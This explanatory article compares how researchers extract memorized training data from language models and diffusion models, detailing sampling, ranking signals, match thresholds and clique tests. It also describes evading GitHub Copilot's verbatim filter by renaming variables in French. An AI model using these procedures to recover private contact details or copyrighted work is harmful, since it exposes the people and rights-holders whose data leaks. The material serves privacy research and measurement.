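# Extracting training data from diffusion models and large language models: shared methods and differences

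## How text and image generators work, and what extraction means

Generative models are programs that learn from a large collection of examples, called training data, and then produce text or images of the same kind. Most of their output is new, but some of it copies the training data. Training-data extraction means deliberately getting a model to produce such copies. It matters mainly because the copies can include private information or copyrighted work.

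Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, first demonstrated training data extraction on a large language model. They extracted more than 600 verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. One passage contained a person's full name, address and phone number. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, and recovered about a hundred of its training images. The overall method stayed almost the same, but the calculations changed because the two kinds of model generate output in very different ways.

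### Text: one token after another

A large language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", for which "time" will probably get the highest probability if the training data include fairy tales. A separate decoding rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. Models that build a sequence piece by piece in this way are called autoregressive.

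Since every step has a probability, the whole sequence has one too, and it is simply the product:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The product of these token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* to give a sense of scale. A long passage with a sizeable probability is therefore unusual and needs explaining. Computing this probability doesn't require generating any text, because one pass of the full passage through the model gives the probability of each token given those before it.

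Perplexity puts the same information on a per-token scale, so that one can compare passages of different lengths:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 100%. An average probability of 90% gives a perplexity of about 1.11, and a model choosing evenly among 20 tokens at each step has a perplexity of 20. Low perplexity is only a hint of memorization, because predictable text, such as a list of the numbers from 1 to 100, also scores very low.

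Training raises the probability of the training texts, or equivalently lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. As Carlini and colleagues observe, the perfect solution to this task would be to memorize which token follows every opening in the training set. Real models fall well short of this. GPT-2's loss on its training data was only about 10% lower than its loss on other text. This gap is an average, so it can be small even when the model has memorized a few hundred passages word for word, but many people took small gaps like this as a sign that large models would not leak training data.

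The decoding rule determines how each next token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Random decoding draws the next token according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding. Top-k decoding draws only from the k most probable tokens.

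Greedy decoding often recovers a memorized passage, but it can fail because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable sequence. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The true next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and did not return to the memorized text. Top-k decoding with k set to 40 had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire continuation on any one attempt.

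### Images: from noise to picture

Nearly all the image generators in the extraction literature are diffusion models. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them as combining a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise with a learned process that reverses it.

In training, the program takes a picture x, picks a random timestep t and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

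xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 (the clean picture) to 0 (nothing but noise). The network f receives the noisy picture and the timestep, and has to predict the noise that went in. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

L(x, t, ε) = ‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖²

The network is trained only to remove noise from images. To generate an image, the program starts with pure random noise, called the seed, removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats until a clean image remains. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step. With samplers that don't, such as a version of the widely used DDIM sampler, the seed and the prompt completely determine the image. Different seeds normally give clearly different images for the same prompt.

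Stable Diffusion and many other large models denoise a compressed version of the picture, then expand it to pixels. Flow-matching models, a related family, use a weighted average of picture and noise, xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) notes that dividing by 1 − t turns this into a clean picture plus scaled noise, so the description above covers both families up to a change of scale.

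A caption steers the process through conditioning. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and the denoising network takes these as an extra input at every step. On its own this steers rather weakly, so most systems add classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes two predictions of the noise, one with the caption and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

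guided prediction = without caption + w × (with caption − without caption)

At w = 1, the rule gives the captioned prediction. Larger values of w make the image follow the caption more closely. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, derives the rule as a blend of a conditional and an unconditional model.

### An exact probability against a noisy loss

A language model gives an exact probability for any passage, but a diffusion model gives no equally convenient measure for an image. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, explains that their training objective comes from a bound on the likelihood of the data. The denoising loss is easy to measure, but it depends on the timestep and the particular noise drawn.

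Nasr and colleagues write that "the loss" of an image is not well defined. To use the loss to tell training images from other images, they had to search for a timestep at which it worked. On their own small models, which had 1,000 timesteps, the useful range was roughly 50 to 300. They guess that the prediction is easy for any image when there is very little noise and hopeless for any image when there is a great deal, so only the timesteps in between separate the two groups. Even at a fixed timestep, the loss varies with the random noise drawn, and they got better results by averaging over several draws.

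Solving a differential equation along the whole path from image to noise gives a diffusion model's likelihood for that image. This is slow, and the result is a density over pixel values rather than the probability of generating that particular image.

A researcher can calculate how often a language model would produce a given passage without generating any text. For a picture, the obvious method is to generate many images and count the matches. This difference may come from whether a model predicts tokens or removes noise, rather than whether it produces text or images, since some image models predict tokens and some text models remove noise.

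### Four words for copying

Writers on this subject use "memorization" and "extraction" loosely, often as synonyms. Cooper and Grimmelmann separate four terms, and the distinctions are worth having.

- **Memorization** is a property of the model. A model has memorized a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.
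- **Reconstruction** is the recovery of such a copy by any means at all, including methods that bypass ordinary generation.
- **Regurgitation** is the output of a near-exact copy during generation, whatever the user had in mind.
- **Extraction** is the deliberate case, where a user sets out to make the model output the copy and succeeds.

So every extraction is also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is evidence of memorization, but a model can memorize an example without regurgitating it, and can regurgitate one without an attacker trying to extract it. For example, Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published to show off GPT-3.

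Memorization happens during training, and the prompt only reveals it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A failed extraction therefore proves little, because the passage may be absent from the model or the attacker may have tried the wrong prompt.

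Some outputs look like copies but fall outside all four terms. Cooper and Grimmelmann show pictures from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator, of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable, but no such picture existed for the model to copy. Similarly, if a user types "Repeat after me" followed by the first line of a Harry Potter novel, a decent chatbot will repeat the line, and the output will match the training data perfectly. Cooper explains that this is not evidence of memorization, because the text came from the prompt.

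In their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues counted a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They admitted in a footnote that any string would meet this definition if the prompt asked the model to repeat it. They avoided this loophole by using only short prompts.

Papers also use these terms differently. Nasr and colleagues use "reconstruction" to mean that an attacker who already has part of a picture recovers the rest, which is much narrower than the sense above. These are technical terms, and what they imply in copyright law is a separate dispute.

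### Membership inference and levels of access

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. It is a weaker attack than extraction, because the attacker must already have the example and learns only whether the model was trained on it. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the example and answers yes if the loss is below some threshold, since training lowers the loss on training examples in particular. Membership inference is still useful for extraction, because an attacker who has generated a million outputs can run a membership test on them to look for the few that are copies of training examples.

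An attacker's access to a model determines what they can compute. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and collect outputs, but research on text and on images uses this label for rather different situations. In Carlini and colleagues' work on text, the black-box attacker can obtain the probability of any sequence. In Nasr and colleagues' work on images, the black-box attacker sees only finished pictures and cannot choose the seed or compute the loss. The text attacker is therefore far better equipped, and comparisons of "black-box" results across the two need to account for what the attacker could see. A chatbot that returns only words limits a text attacker in a similar way. Wei and colleagues add a gray-box level for diffusion models,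 where the attacker can read the half-denoised images between steps but not the weights.

### The five parts of an extraction procedure

Extraction methods vary a lot on the surface, but Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that those for language models all have the same five components: a model, a decoding rule, a rule for choosing prompts, a score for how easily the model produces the candidate, and a verification step that either labels the candidate as memorized or reaches no conclusion. They wrote the definition for text, but it fits images fairly easily if sampling from random seeds replaces the decoding rule. The table gives one small example of each kind.

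| Part | A sentence from *The Great Gatsby* | A portrait of Ann Graham Lotz |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 1 30B, a language model from Meta | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Decoding rule | Top-k, with k = 40 and temperature 1 | Stepwise denoising from a new random seed each time |
| Choice of prompts | The first 25 tokens of the passage | Captions from the training data; for this picture, the name alone is enough |
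| Score | Probability of the exact next 32 tokens: 35.2% | How many of the 500 outputs per prompt are near-identical to each other |
| Verification | Is the probability at least 0.1%? | Is the pixel distance to the training photograph at most 0.15? (It is 0.031.) |

The text example comes from Cooper and colleagues' study of books. The prompt begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy", and a probability of 35.2% means that it takes fewer than three attempts on average to get the rest of the sentence word for word. The 0.1% threshold is strict for the 50-token continuations that the study normally uses, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. This continuation is shorter. The result shows that Llama memorized the sentence, but not necessarily from a copy of the book, since the line is one of the most quoted in the novel and the model may well have picked it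 up from blogs and essays.

The image example is a photograph captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" in the training data. Stable Diffusion's version is grainier and slightly shifted, but plainly the same photograph. The distance between the two is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nasr and colleagues note that saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it at a distance of about 0.02 from the original.

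In the *Gatsby* column, a single number serves as both score and test, whereas the portrait needs two separate measurements. Agreement among the 500 outputs flags a suspicious picture without reference to the training set, and comparison with the original photograph then confirms it. The second measurement is needed partly because the image generator gives no probability for the picture, and partly because the *Gatsby* test started from a passage the researchers already had. When Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 without a particular passage in mind, they also needed two stages. They ranked the model's outputs by how unusually high their likelihood was compared with a reference, then asked GPT-2's developers to check the top candidates against the training data.

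## When an output counts as a copy of a training example

Every extraction study needs a rule for what counts as a match, as GPT-2's developers did when they checked its outputs against the training data. Changing the rule can change the result several-fold. Text allows a simple rule, since two strings of tokens are either identical or not. A generated image almost never has exactly the same pixels as a training image, so image researchers have to decide how similar the two must be to count as a match.

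### Exact matching in text

In the usual test, a researcher splits a passage known to be in the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and counts a match only if the output equals the suffix token for token. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this test with 50-token suffixes in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. The test takes little computation because it compares each output with only one string, but it misses outputs that copy some other training document. When they searched the entire training set for each output instead, they found considerably more memorization, but the search took too much computation to use in their other experiments.

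A data structure called a suffix array makes such searches feasible. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) explains it with the word "banana". Its suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The suffix array lists their starting positions, which are 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Any string that occurs in the data is the beginning of some suffix, so a program can look it up much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The array takes 8 bytes per token, or about 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens.

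Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, used suffix arrays to automatically check billions of tokens of output from open models. For GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues had searched Google by hand for each candidate passage, and GPT-2's developers had then run a looser check on the training data, which accepted a passage if all its runs of three consecutive terms occurred close together. That check avoids missing real copies but can accept passages that are not copies. When Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 attack on open models with automatic checking, it was far more successful than the earlier counts suggested. Those counts had been low mostly because researchers could not verify more outputs.

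### Why 50 tokens

Short matches happen by chance. To set a minimum length for a copy, Nasr and colleagues looked for chance overlaps between RedPajama, a large public training set, and news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to 50 to be conservative. They also required the matching text to have high entropy, meaning it is varied and hard to predict. This excludes repeated spaces and lists of numbers.

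The usual minimum length for text to count as a copy is now 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at about 37 words. In the training set that Carlini, Lee and colleagues used, 50 tokens averaged only 25 words, probably because that data includes a lot of computer code.

Cooper mainly criticizes a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for using a much shorter minimum. The study fine-tuned chatbots, gave them plot summaries of passages from a book, and generated 100 outputs per passage. It then counted every run of five or more words that any output shared with the book. By this measure, some models reproduced 85–90% of a book. But a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in almost any novel, and the summaries had already supplied many of the more distinctive words. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was 20–51% even though no output shared more than 20 consecutive words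 with its passage. Cooper accepts that the paper also found real copies, some of them hundreds of words long, but the coverage figure mixes these with matches that aren't evidence of copying.

A 10-token match is too short to show that an output was copied from training data. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that an open model produced the correct 10-token ending for passages from Wikipedia articles it had never seen about a quarter as often as for passages from its training data.

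### Allowing for small differences in text

Exact matching can also be too strict, because it can miss a long copy that differs by a single character. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) again uses the "careless people" sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, this time with the 13B version of Llama 1. With greedy decoding, the model reproduces the rest of the sentence but ends it with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so an exact test counts the output as a failure.

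Near-verbatim tests measure how much two passages differ and accept anything below a chosen limit. The same team's technical paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), uses two standard distances:

- **Hamming distance** is the number of positions at which the tokens differ.
- **Levenshtein distance**, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one passage into the other.

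Suppose a model outputs one extra token and then copies a 50-token passage exactly. Every copied token has moved one place, so the Hamming distance may be close to 50. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, counting one insertion at the start and one deletion at the end to keep the length the same. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allow up to five edits in 50 tokens. Many of the edits they saw were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

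Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used a different measure, BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. They counted a continuation as memorized if it scored above 0.75 against the true one, which in some settings doubled the number of examples counted as memorized. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that the rule may miss some memorized passages and flag others that a human reader might not see as copies.

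Some copies escape all these measures. Ippolito and colleagues prompted GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, for a famous piece of code from the video game *Quake*. Copilot's filter, which blocks long verbatim matches with public code, blocked the output. When they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the same algorithm with French names, and the filter let it through. Edit distance is also a poor measure of this kind of copying, because a renamed variable adds an edit each time it appears, even though the program's logic stays the same.

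### Distance between pictures

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and a tiny change to any of them breaks an exact match. Merely saving the picture as a JPEG changes a great many. In their work on diffusion models, Nasr and colleagues therefore replaced identity with closeness. By their definition, a training image x is (ℓ, δ)-extractable from a model f if there is an efficient algorithm A, which does not receive x as input, whose output x̂ = A(f) satisfies

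ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

Here ℓ is a distance measure and δ is the largest distance that still counts as a copy. The condition that A does not receive x closes the "Repeat after me" loophole. Without it, an attacker could give the model a slightly noisy version of a picture and get the same picture back.

For ℓ they normally used the normalized Euclidean distance, written ℓ₂:

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

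The sum runs over all d numbers in the picture, each between 0 and 1. The result is a typical difference per number, which is 0 for identical pictures and 1 for a black picture compared with a white one. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" sets δ at 0.15 for Stable Diffusion.

This rule misses some obvious copies. When the researchers inspected the 1,000 top-ranked outputs by eye, they found 13 near-copies that were too far from the original in ℓ₂ to count. The formula also compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, so it can miss a copy that is shifted. Stable Diffusion trains on random square crops of pictures that aren't square, so a thorough check has to compare the generated image with every possible square crop of the original.

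### Counting how often the original occurs

GPT-2 can recite the whole of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that occurs thousands of times in its training data. This is less worrying than reciting a phone number that occurs on one page. Carlini and colleagues expressed the difference with the term k-eidetic memorization, after eidetic (photographic) memory. A model has k-eidetically memorized a string s if s is extractable and appears in at most k training examples:

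|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

Here X is the training set, and s ⊆ x means that the example x contains the string s. Memorization is more striking when k is lower. For GPT-2, an example is a whole web page, so a string that appears ten times on one page and nowhere else still has k = 1.

Nasr and colleagues adapted this to pictures by replacing "contains the string" with "is close to the picture". An image x is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetically memorized if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within δ of it:

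|{y ∈ X : ℓ(x, y) ≤ δ}| ≤ k

The text version can count one line of a long page as memorized, but the image version always compares whole images. In the image version, k also depends on δ, because a looser limit counts more training images as duplicates of x. For this count the researchers used a limit of 0.1, stricter than the 0.15 they used for extraction. It caught almost all duplicates with small changes, such as compression or a slight shift in brightness, and produced very few false matches.

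### When the average misleads

ℓ₂ averages over the whole picture, so a large plain background can outweigh a difference in the subject. Nasr and colleagues ran into this when they compared generated pictures with one another to find prompts that kept producing the same image. Many unrelated pictures came out as similar because they shared a grey background. They therefore cut each picture into 16 square tiles, computed ℓ₂ for each pair of corresponding tiles, and took the largest of the 16 values.

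Suppose 15 tiles agree perfectly and one differs by 0.4, as might happen with two small products photographed on the same background. The tiles are all the same size, so the distance for the whole picture is

√( (15 × 0² + 0.4²) / 16 ) = 0.4 / 4 = 0.1

With a limit of 0.15, the pair counts as a match under the whole-picture test but not under the tile test, because the largest tile distance is 0.4. The tile distance can never be smaller than the whole-picture distance, so at the same limit the tile test is at least as strict. The tile test also rejects a picture that copies 15 tiles exactly and changes one. Nasr and colleagues used tiles only to compare outputs with each other, and used the whole-picture distance for the final comparison with the training image.

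"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports a different problem with the small models it trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. The paper compares every output with every training picture. Even with a very strict distance limit of 0.05, nearly all the "copies" were plain blue skies or green landscapes. A picture of a blue sky is close to many others, so a close match is little evidence of copying. Lists of numbers cause roughly the same problem in text.

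Their solution was to ask whether the nearest training picture is unusually near. For a generated picture x̂ and a training picture x, they computed

ℓ(x̂, x; S) = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / ( α × average of ℓ₂(x̂, y) over all y in S )

where S is the set of the n training pictures closest to x̂, with n = 50 and α = 0.5. A value below 1 means that x is less than half as far away as those 50 neighbours are on average. In one of their examples, a sky lay 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but many others were about as close. If the 50 neighbours average 0.07, say, the formula gives 0.06 / 0.035, or about 1.7. A genuine copy lay slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost all other training pictures were more than 0.2 away. With a neighbour average of 0.2, the result is 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7.

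This relative distance can also miss copies of heavily duplicated images. If the training set contains 50 or more near-duplicates of a picture, they fill S and lower the average distance, so a copy's relative distance is no longer unusually small. This matters little on CIFAR-10 but would be a serious problem for Stable Diffusion, because most of the images researchers extracted from it had many duplicates.

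### A network trained to spot copies

Pixel distances fail when a copy is flipped, cropped or tinted. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, a neural network for detecting such copies, mainly for content moderation. SSCD turns each picture into a short list of numbers called a descriptor. It is trained to produce similar descriptors for altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar ones for different pictures. Researchers compare two pictures by computing the cosine similarity of their descriptors, which is 1 when the descriptors point in the same direction.

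SSCD's developers recommend a cut-off of 0.75, at which 90% of the pairs it flags on a standard copy-detection benchmark are real copies. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, used this cut-off to remove duplicates. In its spot checks, pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates and pairs below it were only related in subject. But the paper also shows images that scored 0.91 and 0.92 despite presenting completely different data under different titles. Removing such images from a dataset does little harm, but in an extraction study they would be false matches.

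Work on memorization often uses lower cut-offs of 0.7 for a verbatim copy and 0.5 for a partial one. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested these cut-offs on 1,500 hand-labelled generated pictures. SSCD separated verbatim copies from new pictures almost perfectly. It also ranked partial copies above new pictures in 99% of random pairs, but the fixed cut-offs classified only 66% of those pictures correctly, so they were in the wrong place for this data. SSCD also gave low scores to some pictures that were nearly identical to the original except in one small region.

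### Partial copies

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) noticed that Stable Diffusion often copied a picture almost completely but varied one part of it. Many of the original pictures came from online shops. A flooring company, for example, had published the same photograph of a room with many different carpets, and the model reproduced the room but changed the colour of the carpet. Webster calls such outputs template verbatims.

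To detect them, Webster retrieves the training pictures most similar to each output, using an index of image descriptors, and covers the variable region with a mask m before comparing:

distance = min over k and j of ‖ m ⊙ (Nₖ(gⱼ) − gⱼ) ‖²

Here gⱼ is the output from the j-th seed, Nₖ(gⱼ) is its k-th nearest training picture, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so masked pixels count as zero. The retrieval step matters because an output may copy a picture with a different caption. The method still misses copies that are cropped differently or slightly distorted, and pictures in which a copied patch has moved. It also needed some manual selection, partly because plain white backgrounds produce false matches.

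A template copy may be trivial or serious, depending on which part is copied. Di and colleagues argue that reproducing a common background does little harm, whereas reproducing a copyrighted object may do a lot of harm, even if it fills only a small part of the picture. Their method, FB-Mem, uses a segmentation program to split the output and the training picture into foreground and background. It then measures similarity with MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. If the whole pictures are similar enough, FB-Mem labels the output a verbatim copy. If not, it checks the foregrounds and then the backgrounds, and labels the output a foreground copy, a background copy or not memorized. When the foreground takes up 3% of the picture or less, the segmentation may have failed, so FB-Mem compares the training picture's foreground with the whole output instead.

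Di and colleagues also found that 20 attempts with a single prompt could produce matches with as many as 17 different training images. A study that compares each output only with the training image belonging to its caption would miss most of these. However, FB-Mem depends on good segmentation, and it would probably miss an object that had moved because it compares images position by position.

None of these methods counts a likeness as a copy unless it comes from a particular training example. Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produces a recognizable picture of him, but Nasr and colleagues found that even the four closest training images were at a distance of more than 0.3. The model has learned what Obama looks like from many photographs rather than copying one. Text models learn facts in a similar way. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 a made-up street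 address in San Francisco, it added a correct postcode, which it must have learned in training. Both teams deliberately exclude most such knowledge from their definitions, though Nasr and colleagues note that new but recognizable pictures of a person can still harm that person's privacy.

### Why the counts don't compare

Cooper and colleagues compared extraction criteria by testing OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. They kept prefixes and suffixes at 50 tokens and changed only the decoding rule and the tolerance. The table shows the share of passages that counted as extracted under each criterion.

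| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k decoding, with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

For the same model and the same passages, the loosest criterion counts more than four times as many copies as the strictest. A difference between two models reported in separate papers could easily be due entirely to the papers using different criteria.

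For images, the criterion can also change how well a remedy appears to work. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed near-duplicates from its training data. In Webster's counts, exact copies fell from 71 in version 1 to 4 in version 2, but template copies fell only from 45 to 21. The thresholds are also hard to compare. Webster's limit for an ordinary match is a squared error of 0.12, which, taken literally, corresponds to about 0.35 on the scale where Nasr and colleagues use 0.15. Webster then removed false matches by hand.

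Nobody has established how many edits to a passage are equivalent to a pixel distance of 0.15, so a threshold for copied text can't be converted into one for copied images. The units of counting also differ. In their study of open language models, Nasr and colleagues counted distinct strings of 50 tokens, so one copied passage of 1,000 tokens can add 951 to the total, while a copied photograph adds one.

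## Generating many outputs and filtering out the memorized ones

In a generate-and-filter attack, an attacker with no particular passage or picture in mind generates a very large number of outputs and looks for copies of training data among them. Most of the outputs will be new, so the attacker needs a signal that picks out the few that are probably memorized. The original attacks targeted GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which are old and small by current standards, so their results are more useful for understanding how the method works than for estimating how much training data today's models leak.

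### Drawing samples from GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues began with the simplest version of this method. They prompted the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) with only the marker that begins a document, and sampled 200,000 outputs of 256 tokens each using top-k decoding with k = 40. They then sorted the outputs by perplexity, lowest first. The top-ranked outputs included the MIT licence, the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live, and the email addresses and Twitter handles of some well-known people. All of this text had probably appeared many times in the training data.

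This version had two problems. The outputs were too similar, with several hundred copying the same Vaughn Live guidelines. Many other low-perplexity outputs repeated a phrase such as "I love you" instead of copying training data.

To get more variety, the researchers tried two other ways of sampling. In one, the temperature started at 10, which makes the choice of tokens close to random, and fell to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so the output could start in many different ways. Keeping the temperature high throughout would not have worked, because a random token would soon have interrupted any memorized passage the model had begun.

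The other way was to start each output with the first 5 to 10 tokens of a text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT-2's training pages came from links on Reddit, so the researchers chose a different source to limit the overlap. They generated 200,000 outputs with each of the three methods, or 600,000 in total.

### Ranking the outputs

Perplexity alone ranks trivial text too highly. The researchers' solution was to look for outputs that GPT-2 finds much more predictable than some second measure does. One such measure is the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 model trained on the same data:

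score = log(perplexity under the largest GPT-2) / log(perplexity under the smaller GPT-2)

A lower score more strongly suggests memorization. Suppose a repeated phrase has a perplexity of 1.10 under the large model and 1.15 under the small one, while a rare web page has perplexities of 1.5 and 20. Ranking by the large model's perplexity alone would put the repeated phrase first. The ratio of the large model's log-perplexity to the small model's is about 0.68 for the phrase and 0.14 for the web page, so ranking by this ratio puts the web page first. This works if the smaller model has too little capacity to memorize rare passages, as the researchers guessed.

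An ordinary file-compression program can also serve as the second measure. The researchers divided the log perplexity of each text by its size after compression with zlib. A repeated phrase compresses to a very small size, which raises its score. A news story or a random serial number compresses much less, so a low perplexity for such a text is more surprising.

In all, they used six ranking signals:

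- the perplexity of the largest GPT-2 model
- the ratio to the Small GPT-2 model
- the ratio to the Medium GPT-2 model
- the ratio to the zlib size
- the ratio to the perplexity of the same text in lower case
- the lowest perplexity in any window of 50 tokens, which can reveal a memorized passage surrounded by new text

The researchers sampled outputs in three ways and ranked each set by six signals, which gave 18 lists. They removed near-duplicates and picked 100 outputs from the top 1,000 of each list, about half of them from the top 250, for a total of 1,800 candidates to check. The table shows how many of the 100 from each list were memorized.

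| Ranking signal | Empty prompt | Falling temperature | Openings of web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to Small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to Medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to zlib size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowest 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Ratio to lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |

In total, 604 different passages were memorized, or 33.5% of the candidates. The entries in the table add up to 734 because some passages appeared in several lists, so about 41% of the individual checks found memorized text.

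The zlib signal found the most copies with every sampling method, but most were common text such as news headlines and licences. Only one was a high-entropy string, such as a random identifier, while the comparisons with the Small and Medium models found 13 and 10. An attacker looking for secrets might therefore prefer a signal with a lower overall success rate.

Of the 604 passages, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. One passage was a random identifier that appeared in only one training document.

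Luck played a large part in finding any given passage. The model did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 passages found with web-page openings when given the same opening again, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text before the memorized part.

### Why 604 was a low count

The 604 passages are about 0.1% of the 600,000 outputs, but the researchers inspected only 1,800 of them and called this percentage an extremely loose lower bound. In a later study of open language models, Nasr and colleagues estimated that the attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data.

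Because that study checked outputs automatically, it didn't need a filter. It used 5-token prompts from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output tokens were memorized, and each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training data. Many of these strings overlap, so these counts aren't directly comparable with the 604 passages, but the difference is still very large.

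More sampling kept producing more copies of training data. With 500 times as much output, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo produced over 30 million different memorized strings. Small samples can also be misleading about which model has memorized more. Pythia 1.4B at first seemed to have memorized more than GPT-Neo, but it stopped producing many new copies sooner, and GPT-Neo's total became larger.

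Better ranking seems to help less. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested newer membership signals on an easier version of the task, ranking a pool of candidate continuations for each prefix. A few gave small, consistent gains over the plain baseline, and most roughly matched it. *AttenMIA* (2026) still uses the original GPT-2 procedure but ranks the outputs by signals from the model's attention layers, which requires white-box access.

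### Choosing captions for Stable Diffusion

To target a particular part of the training data of an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, an attacker needs a caption. In their work on diffusion models, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the captions of some training images. They used the captions of the most duplicated images, because earlier work had found that models are far more likely to memorize duplicated examples.

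Stable Diffusion's training set had 160 million images, too many to find duplicates by comparing the pixels of every pair. The researchers instead used CLIP, a network that summarizes a picture as 512 numbers, and counted two pictures as near-duplicates if their summaries had a high cosine similarity. This cut the computation for each comparison by a factor of more than 1,500.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" took the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 new images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. It used a sampler that removes more noise at each step, which made generation about ten times faster but slightly reduced image quality.

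### Agreement between seeds instead of perplexity

The attacker in this experiment has no probability or loss to rank the pictures by, so the researchers looked for captions that kept giving nearly the same picture with different seeds. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so such a caption has probably triggered a memorized image.

They turned this into a test on a graph:

1. Treat each of the 500 pictures for a caption as a point.
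2. Join two points if the pictures are nearly identical, using the largest distance between corresponding tiles.
3. Find the largest clique, meaning the largest group in which every point is joined to every other.
4. If the clique has at least 10 members, flag its picture as memorized.

Looking for matching pairs is simpler, but it gave more false positives. This is probably because 500 images form 124,750 pairs, and a few of those may well look alike by accident. A clique of 10 images is less likely to form by accident because all 45 of its pairs must match.

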